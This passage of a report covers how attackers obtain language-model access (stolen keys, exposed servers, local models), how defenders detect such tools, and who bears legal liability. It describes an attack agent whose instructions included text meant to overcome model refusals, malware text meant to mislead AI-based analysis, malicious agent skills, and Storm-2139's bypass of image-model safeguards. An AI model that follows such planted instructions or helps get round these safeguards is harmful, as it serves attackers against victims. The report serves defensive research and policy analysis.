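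The tool requested several models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that an Ollama server doesn't offer. Clark concludes that the developer had redirected the tool from paid services to the free server. A ban by any of those three companies would not have prevented the switch.

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec captured a more openly criminal tool with a *honeypot*, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. It reported the tool that October. An AI agent's operators had sent the decoy the agent's complete instructions, expecting a real model to follow them. Markovic (2026) explains in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that the agent was meant to find new targets, break into them, steal credentials and install software that mines cryptocurrency. It could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for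 approval.

Poireault (2026) notes in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that the honeypot didn't carry out the instructions. The finding is therefore good evidence of what the operators intended, but it doesn't show whether the agent worked. Symantec considered none of the individual techniques new, but it thought the agent was dangerous because it combined them and so reduced the skill an attacker needs.

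The agent also looked for gateways to a company's paid accounts with commercial providers. Calls sent through such a gateway would still reach a provider, which could filter them or notice a change in the company's traffic. The operators had prepared for calls to a commercial model by including text intended to overcome its refusals.

Attackers constantly search for open models. Symantec's honeypot recorded more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, though most were searches for models, attempts to use stolen keys and probes for exposed settings files. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign of 35,000 attack sessions that honeypots recorded between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. The attackers found open services, checked that they worked and made money from the access.

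The owner can end the misuse by taking the server off the public internet or password-protecting it. This stops every tool that depends on the server, but the deployers can look for another one. Defenders can exploit that search by setting up decoy servers (honeypots), because a tool that sends its instructions to a decoy reveals its template to them.

### Models on the deployer's or the victim's computer

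The provider is least able to detect or stop misuse when the deployer runs the model privately, as with Lakana 360, because the provider then has no account to ban, no key to revoke and no log of the calls.

A deployer who controls the model can also remove its safeguards. The hacking tool that Sysdig observed requested, among other models, a version of Llama 3.3 70B altered so that it would no longer refuse.

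How much hardware limits a deployer depends on where the model runs. A scammer or a surveillance agency can keep it on a powerful server, where the file's size hardly matters and the limits are the cost of the equipment and the quality of the available models. Quality probably matters less for writing flirtatious messages than for planning a break-in, where one wrong command can ruin the attack. If the deployer rents the server, the hosting company can still shut it down after a complaint, even if it never looks at the model's calls.

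Malware faces tighter limits because it runs on the victim's computer. It can contact a model on the attacker's server, as PromptLock did in the laboratory, but then defenders may be able to find and block the connection. To avoid that, it has to carry its own model.

Models are large files. A parameter often takes up two bytes, so a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs about 3 gigabytes. Compressing each parameter to half a byte cuts this to about 750 megabytes, usually with some loss of quality. Either download would be conspicuous, since malware is often only a few megabytes. The model also has to fit in the computer's memory and uses processor time whenever it runs, so the victim may notice the computer slowing down.

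In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) tested seven small models, with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on two tasks that malware might perform after a break-in. Under the best conditions, the largest model almost always produced working code within five attempts. But the researchers concluded that the models still need too much computing power for widespread use in today's malware. They expect this obstacle to shrink as small models improve.

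Malware would not need to bring its own model if the victim's computer already had one. Hortea and colleagues cite a proof of concept that uses resources already on the victim's machine to run or call a language model. As more people install local models for ordinary work, the difficulty of delivering a large model file may protect them less.

### Which controls still work

The table compares five controls for each route. *Network detection* means looking for suspicious connections, and *endpoint detection* means looking for suspicious behaviour on the computer where a program runs. The entries are based on how each route works rather than on tests. "Yes" means that a control can still help, though it may miss some tools.

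Endpoint detection applies only when the tool runs on a computer that a defender can monitor. Malware usually does, but a scam chatbot normally runs on its operator's server. A tool may also have more than one source of model access (CLOSEDQUORUM uses four providers), so blocking one may not be enough.

| Access route | Account ban | Key revocation | Prompt filter | Network detection | Endpoint detection |
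|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's own account | Yes, until they open another | Yes, until they create another key | Yes | Partly, since ordinary software makes similar calls | Yes |
| Stolen key | No, it cuts off the victim | Yes, if the owner finds every key | Yes | Partly, for the same reason | Yes |
| Reseller | Partly, since other accounts remain | Partly, since other keys remain | Yes | Partly, if the reseller's servers are known | Yes |
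| Victim's own AI tools | No, it cuts off the victim | Only by logging the victim out | Yes | Rarely, since the traffic looks normal | Yes |
| Someone else's open server | No | Usually no key to revoke | Only if the owner adds one | Yes, if someone monitors the server | Yes |
| Model on the deployer's server | No | No | No | Partly, if malware has to contact the server | Yes |
| Model on the victim's computer | No | No | No | No model calls to detect | Yes, and the model itself is a clue |

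## How can the tools be found outside the provider?

If a harmful tool runs on a stolen key or a local model, the provider may have no useful account to investigate, but other people can still find the tool. Security researchers search collections of suspicious files for signs that a program calls a model, and companies monitor their own computers and networks. Some marketplaces check software before anyone installs it.

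### What the tool's own files contain

A program that calls a hosted model needs an address to send the request to, an account key and instructions. Developers usually store all three in the program, so anyone with a copy of the file can look for them. Ordinary malware also contains addresses, but each attacker tends to use different servers. Programs that call models mostly contact the same few providers, so one search can find many unrelated tools.

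API keys are easy to search for because each provider's keys have a recognisable form. Prompt templates stand out because they are in plain language. VOLTA's template, for example, tells the model to act as an intelligence analyst and rank what the victim owns, and Windows programs rarely contain instructions like these.

Some tools contain fewer of these traces. NIK C2 receives its prompts from the attacker's control panel and can use the victim's key, so a copy of the implant may reveal little more than OpenAI's address. A tool with a local model doesn't need a provider's address or key, but it still needs instructions for the model and software to run it. A developer can also encrypt the stored text, but the program has to decrypt it before sending it.

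File searches are least useful for tools that stay on their operator's server. Scam chatbots and propaganda programs usually stay there, so their victims receive messages but no copy of the program.

### A year of samples on VirusTotal

The VirusTotal service scans uploaded files with many antivirus products. Security companies can also search the files others have uploaded. Google found PROMPTFLUX while scanning these uploads, according to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025).

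Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, in *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, describe how SentinelLABS searched the collection:

1. The researchers searched a year of VirusTotal samples.
2. They wrote rules in YARA, a language for describing patterns in files, to match the forms of different providers' keys. OpenAI's keys, for instance, contain a fixed identifier written in Base64, an encoding that turns data into ordinary characters.
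3. They also searched programs for text with the structure of a prompt.
4. They used small language models to judge whether the prompts had a malicious purpose.

The search found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different keys. According to Security Affairs, most were harmless software in which someone had left a key. The researchers also searched for prompts and found MalTerminal and many other offensive tools that use a model.

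An API key in a file is weak evidence that the program is harmful. In an invented example, 70 of 7,000 samples with keys are malicious. An antivirus product that deleted all 7,000 would be wrong 99% of the time. If a classifier read the prompts and flagged 95% of the malicious samples and 2% of the harmless ones, it would pick out about 67 malicious and 139 harmless samples. Two-thirds of its flags would still be wrong, so blocking every flagged program automatically would break other people's software, but a researcher could read the 206 prompts in a few days.

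The innocent leaks are also a security problem, because a criminal with access to the same files could use the keys for LLMjacking. Providers can revoke the keys if researchers report them.

The purpose of some tools' prompts is also harder to judge. A classifier would probably flag the kitchenware shop's request for abusive messages, but it might miss the false invoice reminders or HONESTCUE's ordinary-looking prompts.

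### Talos's CAIRN toolkit

In September 2026, Cisco Talos released CAIRN, an open-source toolkit for this kind of search. Fetterman (2026), in *Introducing CAIRN*, explains that it works entirely from metadata, or information about files. This includes text extracted from a file, the labels antivirus products give it, and records of what it did in a *sandbox*, an isolated system for running suspicious programs. Analysts can therefore search many samples without downloading or running any malware themselves. (A different tool, also called Cairn, is an AI agent framework that attackers used to break into organisations, according to Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026).)

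CAIRN has up to 24 filters for selecting candidates. The table shows four of them, each with an invented example of a harmless program that the filter might also select.

| What the filter searches for | Examples | Harmless program that might match |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers' addresses | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Gemini | A customer-service bot |
| Python libraries for working with models | LangChain, LiteLLM | The shop's review summariser |
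| Software for running models locally | Ollama, llama.cpp | A private note-taking assistant |
| Code that lets a model use tools, together with terms for attacks | Function calls | A security tester's agent |

YARA rules then sort the candidates into three tiers:

- **Tier 1** means that AI-related traces are present, such as a provider's address.
- **Tier 2** means that a combination of traces suggests the program uses AI in its operation, for example alongside a known command-and-control method.
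- **Tier 3** means that the sample matches the confirmed characteristics of a named malware family.

The shop's original review summariser and its harassment tool would both belong in tier 1. Neither would probably go further, because their code is identical.

CAIRN can also connect samples through shared features, including the account that uploaded them, the domains they use and the outside functions they import (Markovic, 2026, *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*). An analyst who has confirmed one malicious sample can follow these connections to earlier versions or to other tools by the same developer.

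Talos used CAIRN to find CLOSEDQUORUM and later VOLTA. A search for common AI libraries could easily miss VOLTA, because it builds its requests without one and labels them as coming from a web browser, but the file still contains OpenRouter's address. Finding the file is especially useful here because, as Fetterman notes, the attacker has no server of their own for defenders to block. Some malware also contains text meant to mislead AI-based analysis, but Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, found that the best techniques worked in only about 35% of test runs and that defenders can always detect the text.

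CAIRN can show that a developer prepared a program to call a model, but not that the call works. Talos never saw the whole of CLOSEDQUORUM running, for example. The notes for *Your AI Malware Experiments Are Showing*, an episode of the Beers with Talos podcast with Fetterman, say that finding out whether the AI in malware works takes much more investigation.

Stored text also cannot show whether anyone has used the program against a victim or whether a model wrote it. But providers could search the conversations in which their models built programs for any template found this way.

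### On the victim's network

A company can monitor which of its computers contact model providers. Before connecting to a provider, a program normally looks up the provider's domain name through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. CraftedSignal's *Malware Leveraging Large Language Model Endpoints for Command and Control* (2024) describes a rule that raises an alert when the program making this lookup is a common Windows scripting utility or lacks a digital signature identifying its publisher. PROMPTFLUX would probably trigger such a rule because it is a script that contacts Gemini.

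The alert's usefulness depends on what the computer normally does. A machine that controls factory equipment may have no reason to contact OpenAI, so even one request is worth investigating. At a software company, employees may routinely write and run unsigned programs that call models. The connection is usually encrypted, so someone monitoring the network can see the provider's name but not the prompt, and a disguise like LAMEHUG's can make even the name seem unsuspicious.

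The rule would miss malware that makes its calls through a trusted program. QUIETVAULT and the malicious versions of Nx used AI assistants that were already on the victim's computer, so the requests came from software the company might have approved. A signed program can also be malicious. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) describes a fake Dropbox installer with a signature in Dropbox's name, though the malware it installed did not call a model.

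Malware that contacts a provider isn't necessarily using a model to write or decide anything. Akamai cites SesameOp, a backdoor whose operators used OpenAI's API as a command-and-control channel. Akamai's researchers later found other malware that hid its traffic among ordinary requests to language models.

Talos recommends looking for combinations of behaviour instead of blocking providers' domains. Its researchers, quoted by Decipher, say that many legitimate programs contact DeepSeek, Gemini or Discord. Far fewer contact several such services while also reading the part of Windows that holds login secrets or inserting code into another program.

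Suppose a company has 2,000 computers, and 400 of them contact a model provider on a typical day. On ten computers, a program reads the protected login secrets, perhaps because it is security software. An alert for the first behaviour alone would flag 400 computers a day, and an alert for the second alone would flag ten. If the two behaviours are unrelated, an alert that requires both would flag only about two. Requiring the same program to do both would reduce the number further. However, this alert would miss malware that only calls a model and sends a few messages.

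A company could instead allow only approved programs to contact model providers. This would work better for an office where everyone uses the same assistant than for a team that writes new AI software every week. It would also not affect a model that runs on the victim's computer.

### What the program does on the computer

Endpoint detection can find malware even if it doesn't detect the malware's use of a model. A program that steals passwords has to open the places where the computer stores them, even if a model wrote its code a second ago.

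Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 samples of AI-related malware and searched for them in records from customers' computers. Only 12 appeared, and the company's software raised alerts for all of them. Unit 42 concluded that ordinary methods, such as analysing a program's behaviour and running it in a sandbox, were enough to catch them.

The rest of the collection was mostly proof-of-concept code, files that companies had uploaded to test their defences, and ordinary malware with AI branding. A search of VirusTotal can therefore return many samples even when attacks are rare, because many people are experimenting or several security teams have uploaded the same file.

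But the study is weak evidence about malware that calls a model while it runs. Unit 42 included malware that a model had helped to write and cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in their filenames. It doesn't describe any of the five families found on customers' computers as calling a model at runtime. The records ended in June 2025, the month Google identified LAMEHUG and PROMPTFLUX. Because the team searched for samples it already had, the perfect detection rate doesn't measure how many unknown tools went unnoticed.

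Unit 42 claims more broadly that AI changes how malware is written but not how it runs. That fits those five families but not PromptLock, which requested new code from a model at each stage. Behavioural detection might still have caught PromptLock encrypting files.

Security teams now have common names for some of these methods. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques that involve AI. The ATLAS entry *Generate Malicious Commands* covers using language models to produce commands during an attack and lists LAMEHUG as an example. Another entry, *AI Service API*, covers attackers who hide their commands in an AI service's normal traffic.

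Shared names for techniques make it easier to compare incidents and to check which techniques a company's defences cover. These techniques are less well linked to specific defences. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive methods, does not yet list any artifacts (the files, connections and other objects that a defender could examine) for either technique.

### Checks before installation

A marketplace can examine a tool before anyone downloads it. OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own machines. Its marketplace, ClawHub, offers *skills*, which are packages of instructions and sometimes scripts that teach the agent a new task. A malicious skill needs no API key of its own, because the user's agent reads the instructions and carries them out with whatever model it already uses.

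In February 2026, the company Koi Security reviewed all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* reports that 335 of them belonged to one campaign. The high share is therefore not evidence of hundreds of separate attackers.

OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal now scans every skill published on ClawHub. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* describes the process:

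1. ClawHub computes a fingerprint of the skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's database.
2. If the fingerprint is unknown, VirusTotal's Code Insight, an AI-based analysis service, examines the whole package.
3. ClawHub approves skills that the analysis classes as harmless.

The second step is necessary because changing a single character changes a skill's fingerprint. Code Insight reads the skill's main instructions, then any scripts they mention. It commonly flags skills that download and run outside code, read stored passwords or tell the user to switch off security features. Some legitimate skills do these things too, such as one that installs a program or works with a password manager.

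A skill can also be unsafe when its developer meant no harm. TechInformed reports that the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and found that 283 of them, about 7%, had critical flaws that exposed credentials. That figure isn't comparable with Koi's 12%, because a careless developer can expose credentials without meaning to steal them.

The marketplace can scan the complete package, including the instructions, while the builder model may receive requests for a tool's parts in separate conversations. But the maintainers of OpenClaw warn that scanning is "not a silver bullet". For example, a skill could download its instructions from a website, and its author could replace them after ClawHub has approved the package. Scanning also can't stop someone from installing a harmless skill and changing its template.

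People can also install skills from outside the marketplace. VirusTotal (2026) describes two experimental plug-ins, one for OpenClaw and one for another agent, Hermes, that give the agent access to VirusTotal's checks. The agent can then consider the result before it acts, instead of leaving a person to check afterwards. This protects users who might install a harmful tool by mistake, but not the targets of a tool like Lakana 360, whose operator knows what it does and never publishes it.

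## Who is responsible for what the tool does?

Someone who uses a tool to cheat people is legally responsible for the fraud, whichever model wrote the tool. Current law is less clear about the companies that supplied the models and the hosting, but a company probably owes the victims nothing unless it knew about the fraud and went on helping.

### A rental scam and its parties

Suppose a user tells Company A's model that he works for a letting agency and asks for a bot that answers questions about flats. He publishes the finished bot on an app platform, which connects it to Company B's model. He then rewrites the prompt template so that the bot poses as a human agent, writes to people looking for a flat and asks them to pay a €600 deposit, before any viewing, for flats that don't exist.

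The bot runs for 60 days and takes money from five people a day. Its 300 victims, half in the EU and half in California, lose €180,000 in total. At the end of the tenth day, one victim sends the platform proof that a flat is fake, but nobody there reads the message.

| Party | What it knew | What it could foresee | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, who is also the deployer | Everything | The losses | The whole scam, at any time |
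| Company A, the builder model's provider | His description and the code | That some people misuse messaging bots | The writing of the code, but nothing afterwards |
| Platform | His account details, the app and the unread complaint | This fraud, if someone had read the complaint | The bot, by taking it down |
| Company B, the runtime model's provider | The template and the chats, including any in which victims said the flat was fake | This fraud, if it had noticed those chats | The calls, until he switched to another model |

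If the platform had removed the bot when the complaint arrived, 50 people would have lost money instead of 300, and the other 250 would have kept a total of €150,000, unless the user had moved the bot elsewhere. Company A could have prevented the scam only by refusing a request that honest letting agents also make.

The person who asks a model to build a tool may not be the person who deploys it. If a freelance developer has a model build a bot and sells it to a client who uses it to run a scam, the freelancer's responsibility depends mainly on what he knew. He did little wrong if he believed the client was honest, but if he wrote the fake listings, he took part in the fraud.

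### Which laws apply

The table shows how the main EU and US laws apply to the scam as of December 2026. The ordinary fraud laws of EU countries also apply to the user.

| Law | Does it reach the scam? | Against whom? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: ban on harmful manipulation | Probably | The user |
| EU AI Act: duty to disclose a chatbot | Yes | The user |
| EU AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | Only in the background | Companies A and B |
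| EU AI Act: duties for repurposed high-risk systems | No | Nobody |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No, because the victims lost only money | Nobody |
| US wire fraud law | Yes | The user and anyone who knowingly helped |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Only if he used stolen access | The user |
| US product liability law | Probably not | Nobody |
| California's AB 316 | Yes, but it only removes one defence | Anyone sued who developed, modified or used the AI |
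| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | Nobody |

### The EU's AI Act

In the AI Act, the "provider" of an AI system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A "deployer" is whoever uses a system under their own authority. One person can be both, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The user in the rental scam is probably both, since he had the bot developed and then ran it. Calling the scam a private project would not exempt him from a deployer's duties, because the Commission never regards criminal activity as purely personal.

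The Act bans some forms of manipulation outright. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, lists the conditions:

1. Someone markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. It aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect.
4. It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

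The law firm Freshfields notes that significant harm includes financial harm. The rental bot seems to meet all four conditions, although a regulator might have to argue that €600 is a significant loss, which is easier to show if the tenant has a low income.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers providers and deployers, each within their own responsibilities. The ban is hard to apply to Companies A and B, because they supply general models and neither designed the bot to deceive anyone. But the Commission's guidelines also take into account who in the chain is "best placed" to prevent harm, which could support a duty on Company B to take reasonable precautions.

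The user also broke a simpler rule. Article 50 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires the provider of a chatbot to design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. A scammer is unlikely to obey it, but a regulator could prove this violation from the chats and the template, without showing where the money went.

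Companies A and B have separate duties as developers of general-purpose models. If a model could pose risks to the EU market as a whole, its developer must evaluate and secure it and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. The code covers harmful manipulation, but it focuses on large populations and powerful decision-makers, so a scam with 300 victims would hardly count.

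The user didn't take over Company B's duties by changing the template. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a threshold where a modified model is treated as a new one only if the modification used about a third as much computing power as the original training. Rewriting a prompt involves no training, so it doesn't meet that threshold.

Other rules do transfer responsibility when someone changes an AI system, but only if the system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online edition of the amended text, makes a business the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new high-risk purpose. For example, an employer who rewrote the letting bot's template to rank job applicants could become the provider of a high-risk hiring system. The original provider would then have to supply documentation,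 explain known limitations and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

Rental fraud is not on the Act's high-risk list, so turning the bot into a hiring tool could trigger more of these duties than turning it into a scam bot. Many of the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in July 2026 postponed them to 2027 and 2028.

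### Product liability in the EU

The EU's revised product liability rules look more useful to victims, because they cover software and don't require proof that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats the developer of a program or AI system as a manufacturer. The makers of defective components can be liable too, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write them into national law.

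The rental victims would still get nothing, because the directive doesn't compensate people who have lost only money. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and the loss of personal data. A victim who became ill because of the scam might have a claim, but would also have to show that the software was defective. Company B's model wrote polite messages as instructed, which is not obviously a defect. Company A would be even harder to hold liable, because the directive does not treat source code on its own as a product.

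A talking toy fits these rules much better. If an AI teddy bear explained how to light matches and a child was burned, the family could argue that the toy was less safe than people are entitled to expect. They could claim against the toymaker, and perhaps against the company whose model the toy used. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* explains that when several companies are liable for the same damage, each can be liable for all of it. The family would therefore not have to work out each company's share before being paid.

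### Law in the United States

American prosecutors would probably charge the user with wire fraud, the federal crime of using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money by deception. They could also charge anyone who knowingly helped him. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mostly punishes people who enter computers without permission, so it could apply if he had run the bot on a stolen API key.

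The victims in California could sue the user if they could find him, but they would struggle to hold the companies liable for helping him. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by letting the group use their services and failing to remove it. That case concerned an anti-terrorism law, but it suggests that the rental victims would need evidence that the platform or Company B had knowingly helped with this fraud, and the unread complaint might not be enough.

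Product liability is unlikely to help them either. In most states, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a defective product. These rules generally exclude purely financial losses, and courts still disagree about whether software is a product.

California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. If the rental bot invented a rival tenant to hurry a victim into paying, the user could not argue in defence that the model made up the lie on its own, even if the template never mentioned a rival.

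The law matters more when nobody intended fraud. If an honest agency's bot made up a deposit, the agency could not escape liability by arguing that the bot had acted on its own. But the tenant would still need a legal ground for suing, such as the agency's carelessness. The law firm Baker Botts calls this prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants may still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. Company A could make both arguments, since its model wrote a harmless program and the user added the deception later.

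Despite these limits, the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology association TechNet opposed the bill, while the state's labour federation supported it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

Two newer state laws apply directly to the largest AI developers but are aimed at disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes theft by deception that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but the rental scam took about €180,000, far below the damage threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims. It covers developers with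 more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

### What providers' terms put on customers

Providers use contracts to pass much of the responsibility to their customers. Anthropic's usage policy makes people responsible for the agents they build. OpenAI applies its rules to every developer who uses its API. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI has said toy companies, not OpenAI, must "keep minors safe". Business terms often also require a customer to cover the provider's costs if someone sues over the customer's misuse.

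In the rental scam, Company B's direct customer may be the platform. Under their contracts, the platform would then be responsible to Company B for what its users do, and the user would be responsible to the platform. These contracts let Company B cut off the platform and let the platform remove the bot. They offer little help to the victims, who never signed them, and a scammer's promise to cover legal costs is hard to enforce if the scammer gave a false name.

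Providers often know very little about the customers who make these promises. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested the sign-up process at five AI companies. Landymore reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for only basic details, such as an email address and a credit card number, and nothing substantive about the planned product. Anthropic asked what the testers would use its models for and whether the product was for minors. The testers then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes.

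Such questions are more useful with careless companies than with scammers, who would lie. A careless company may answer honestly and then receive a warning or closer checks.

### Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen access

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over a network it calls Storm-2139. Its *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that they used stolen API keys and their own software to access OpenAI's image models on Azure, bypass the safeguards, and generate thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

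Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images. Microsoft accuses every defendant of knowingly helping the others, so by its theory the people who supplied the software share responsibility for the images. It also sued three users who apparently made nothing that broke its content rules, because it considered their access itself unlawful.

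Microsoft brought claims under federal laws on computer crime, copyright, trademarks and racketeering, and under Virginia law. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the network depended on. Some members then began to blame one another, and several suspected members did so in messages to Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft later named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It dropped its civil claims against a person in Illinois to avoid interfering with a possible criminal case. No final judgment seems to be public, so Microsoft's claims remain allegations.

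The case shows that a provider can pursue toolmakers as well as the people who use their tools. But Microsoft could sue because the network had used its customers' keys to access its computers without permission. Company B would find it harder to sue in the rental scam, because the user paid for his calls. It could sue him for breaking its terms, but any damages would go to Company B, not to the tenants. The celebrities in the images were not plaintiffs in Microsoft's case either.

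### OpenAI and the teddy bear

The Singapore company FoloToy sold an AI teddy bear called Kumma to the public. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Trouble in Toyland* (2025) tested four toys with AI chatbots. Kumma discussed sexual fetishes in detail and told the testers where to find dangerous objects. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but it also gave advice about knives, pills and matches when it ran on a model from the French company Mistral.

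OpenAI suspended the toymaker FoloToy within days for breaking its rules on protecting minors, as Veltman reported in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). OpenAI said it monitors compliance with those rules, but it acted after an outside group had tested and publicised the toy.

Despite the suspension, FoloToy put the bear back on sale after a week-long safety review. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that customers could choose OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 for the toy. But AFP found a statement on FoloToy's website that the bear used Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In 2026, OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, although FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1. The claim may have been false, or FoloToy may have opened another account.

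Shops and state governments have since acted against the toys themselves. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports that Amazon removed toys from at least eight brands and now requires advance approval for AI toys. The child-advocacy group Fairplay, which announced the removals, said a few toys had slipped through. California has banned the manufacture and sale of certain AI companion toys for children under 16. The ban starts in January 2027 and lasts four years. New York's ban covers children aged 12 and under, starts in February 2027 and lasts five years.

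These measures apply to the product, so a toymaker can't avoid them by changing models. They suit a physical toy better than the rental bot, which needs no shop and could reappear under a new name the next day. They also remove good toys along with bad ones. Amazon removed a toy made by the company Miko, which says PIRG found that this toy had the most consistent safeguards.

### Who should pay?

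Many people would place all the responsibility on the deployer. In the rental scam, only the user knew that the flats didn't exist, and he chose the victims and took their money. If Companies A and B had to pay for his fraud, they might refuse to help honest letting agents or read far more of their customers' conversations. Telephone companies don't usually compensate people who lose money to a scam call.

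But the victims may never find the deployer, or he may have spent the money. If only he can be liable, Company B also has little financial reason to look for fraud in its logs. R.J. Cross of PIRG makes a similar complaint about toys, accusing AI companies of "leaving child safety up to unvetted third parties and walking away". A third party, such as a bank, could compensate the victims instead. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half.

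The British rule is close to an idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), where the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to take precautions. In an invented example, 10,000 letting bots run on Company B's model, one of them is the rental scam, and checking each bot costs €5.

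| Who checks | Cost of checks | Chance of catching the scam before it takes money | Average loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company B, using the calls | €50,000 | 50% | €90,000 |
| Company A, using 10,000 build conversations | €50,000 | 10% | €18,000 |

On these figures, checking is worthwhile for Company B but not for Company A. The platform had an even cheaper option in reading one complaint, which would have taken a few minutes and could have saved €150,000.

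Nobody has published real figures of this kind, and who could prevent the harm most cheaply changes from one tool to another. Anthropic was well placed to stop Lakana 360 because Claude did most of the engineering and the finished platform ran on local models. When a tool runs on a stolen key, the cheapest precaution may be a spending cap set by the key's owner. If a company had to wait for a court to decide who could have acted most cheaply, it would not know in advance which checks to pay for.

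Other scholars would spread responsibility along the supply chain. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that harm can result from several companies' systems working together, while each company sees only the part of the chain nearest to it, a limit the paper calls the "accountability horizon". The chain also keeps changing. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that a new use can bring new legal duties, so companies need to plan for such changes.

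How much the victims recover depends on how the law divides liability. Suppose a court found the user 80% responsible for the rental scam, the platform 15% and Company B 5%, and the user had disappeared. If each party were liable only for its own share, the victims would recover €36,000 of their €180,000. If each were liable for the whole amount, the victims could recover everything, but Company B might have to pay the full €180,000 despite being only 5% responsible.

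Shared responsibility can also leave everyone waiting for someone else to act. Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* and found that working on separate modules encouraged them to treat ethical problems as someone else's job.

For fraud like the rental scam, it is probably fairest to make suppliers pay according to what they knew. The user would owe the full loss. The platform might owe up to €150,000, the amount lost after the complaint arrived, and Company A would owe nothing. Company B's share would depend on whether it had noticed the chats in which victims said the flats were fake.

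This rule rewards companies that avoid finding out, so a platform could stop reading its complaints. To prevent that, the law can require a working complaints channel and treat a clear report as knowledge, whether or not anyone reads it. The EU's Digital Services Act does something similar for companies that host content. They lose their protection from liability if they know about illegal material and fail to act quickly, and a sufficiently precise notice can count as knowledge.

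### Developers of open-weight models

If the user had run an open-weight model on his own server, the model's developer could not have seen the chats or stopped the calls. The developer's responsibility would therefore depend almost entirely on what it did before release, such as how it tested the model and whether it trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

EU law is more lenient with open-source software, within limits. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems, but not prohibited systems or chatbots that must disclose that they are AI. The user could not avoid these rules by publishing the rental bot's code. The product liability directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for the defects.

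The AI Act's rules for providers may not cover people who strip the safeguards from an open model. Retraining a model to stop refusing usually takes far less than a third of the computing power used to train it originally, so the person who does it would not normally become the new provider of a general-purpose model under the Act. The original developer didn't make the change and may have no way to find out who did.

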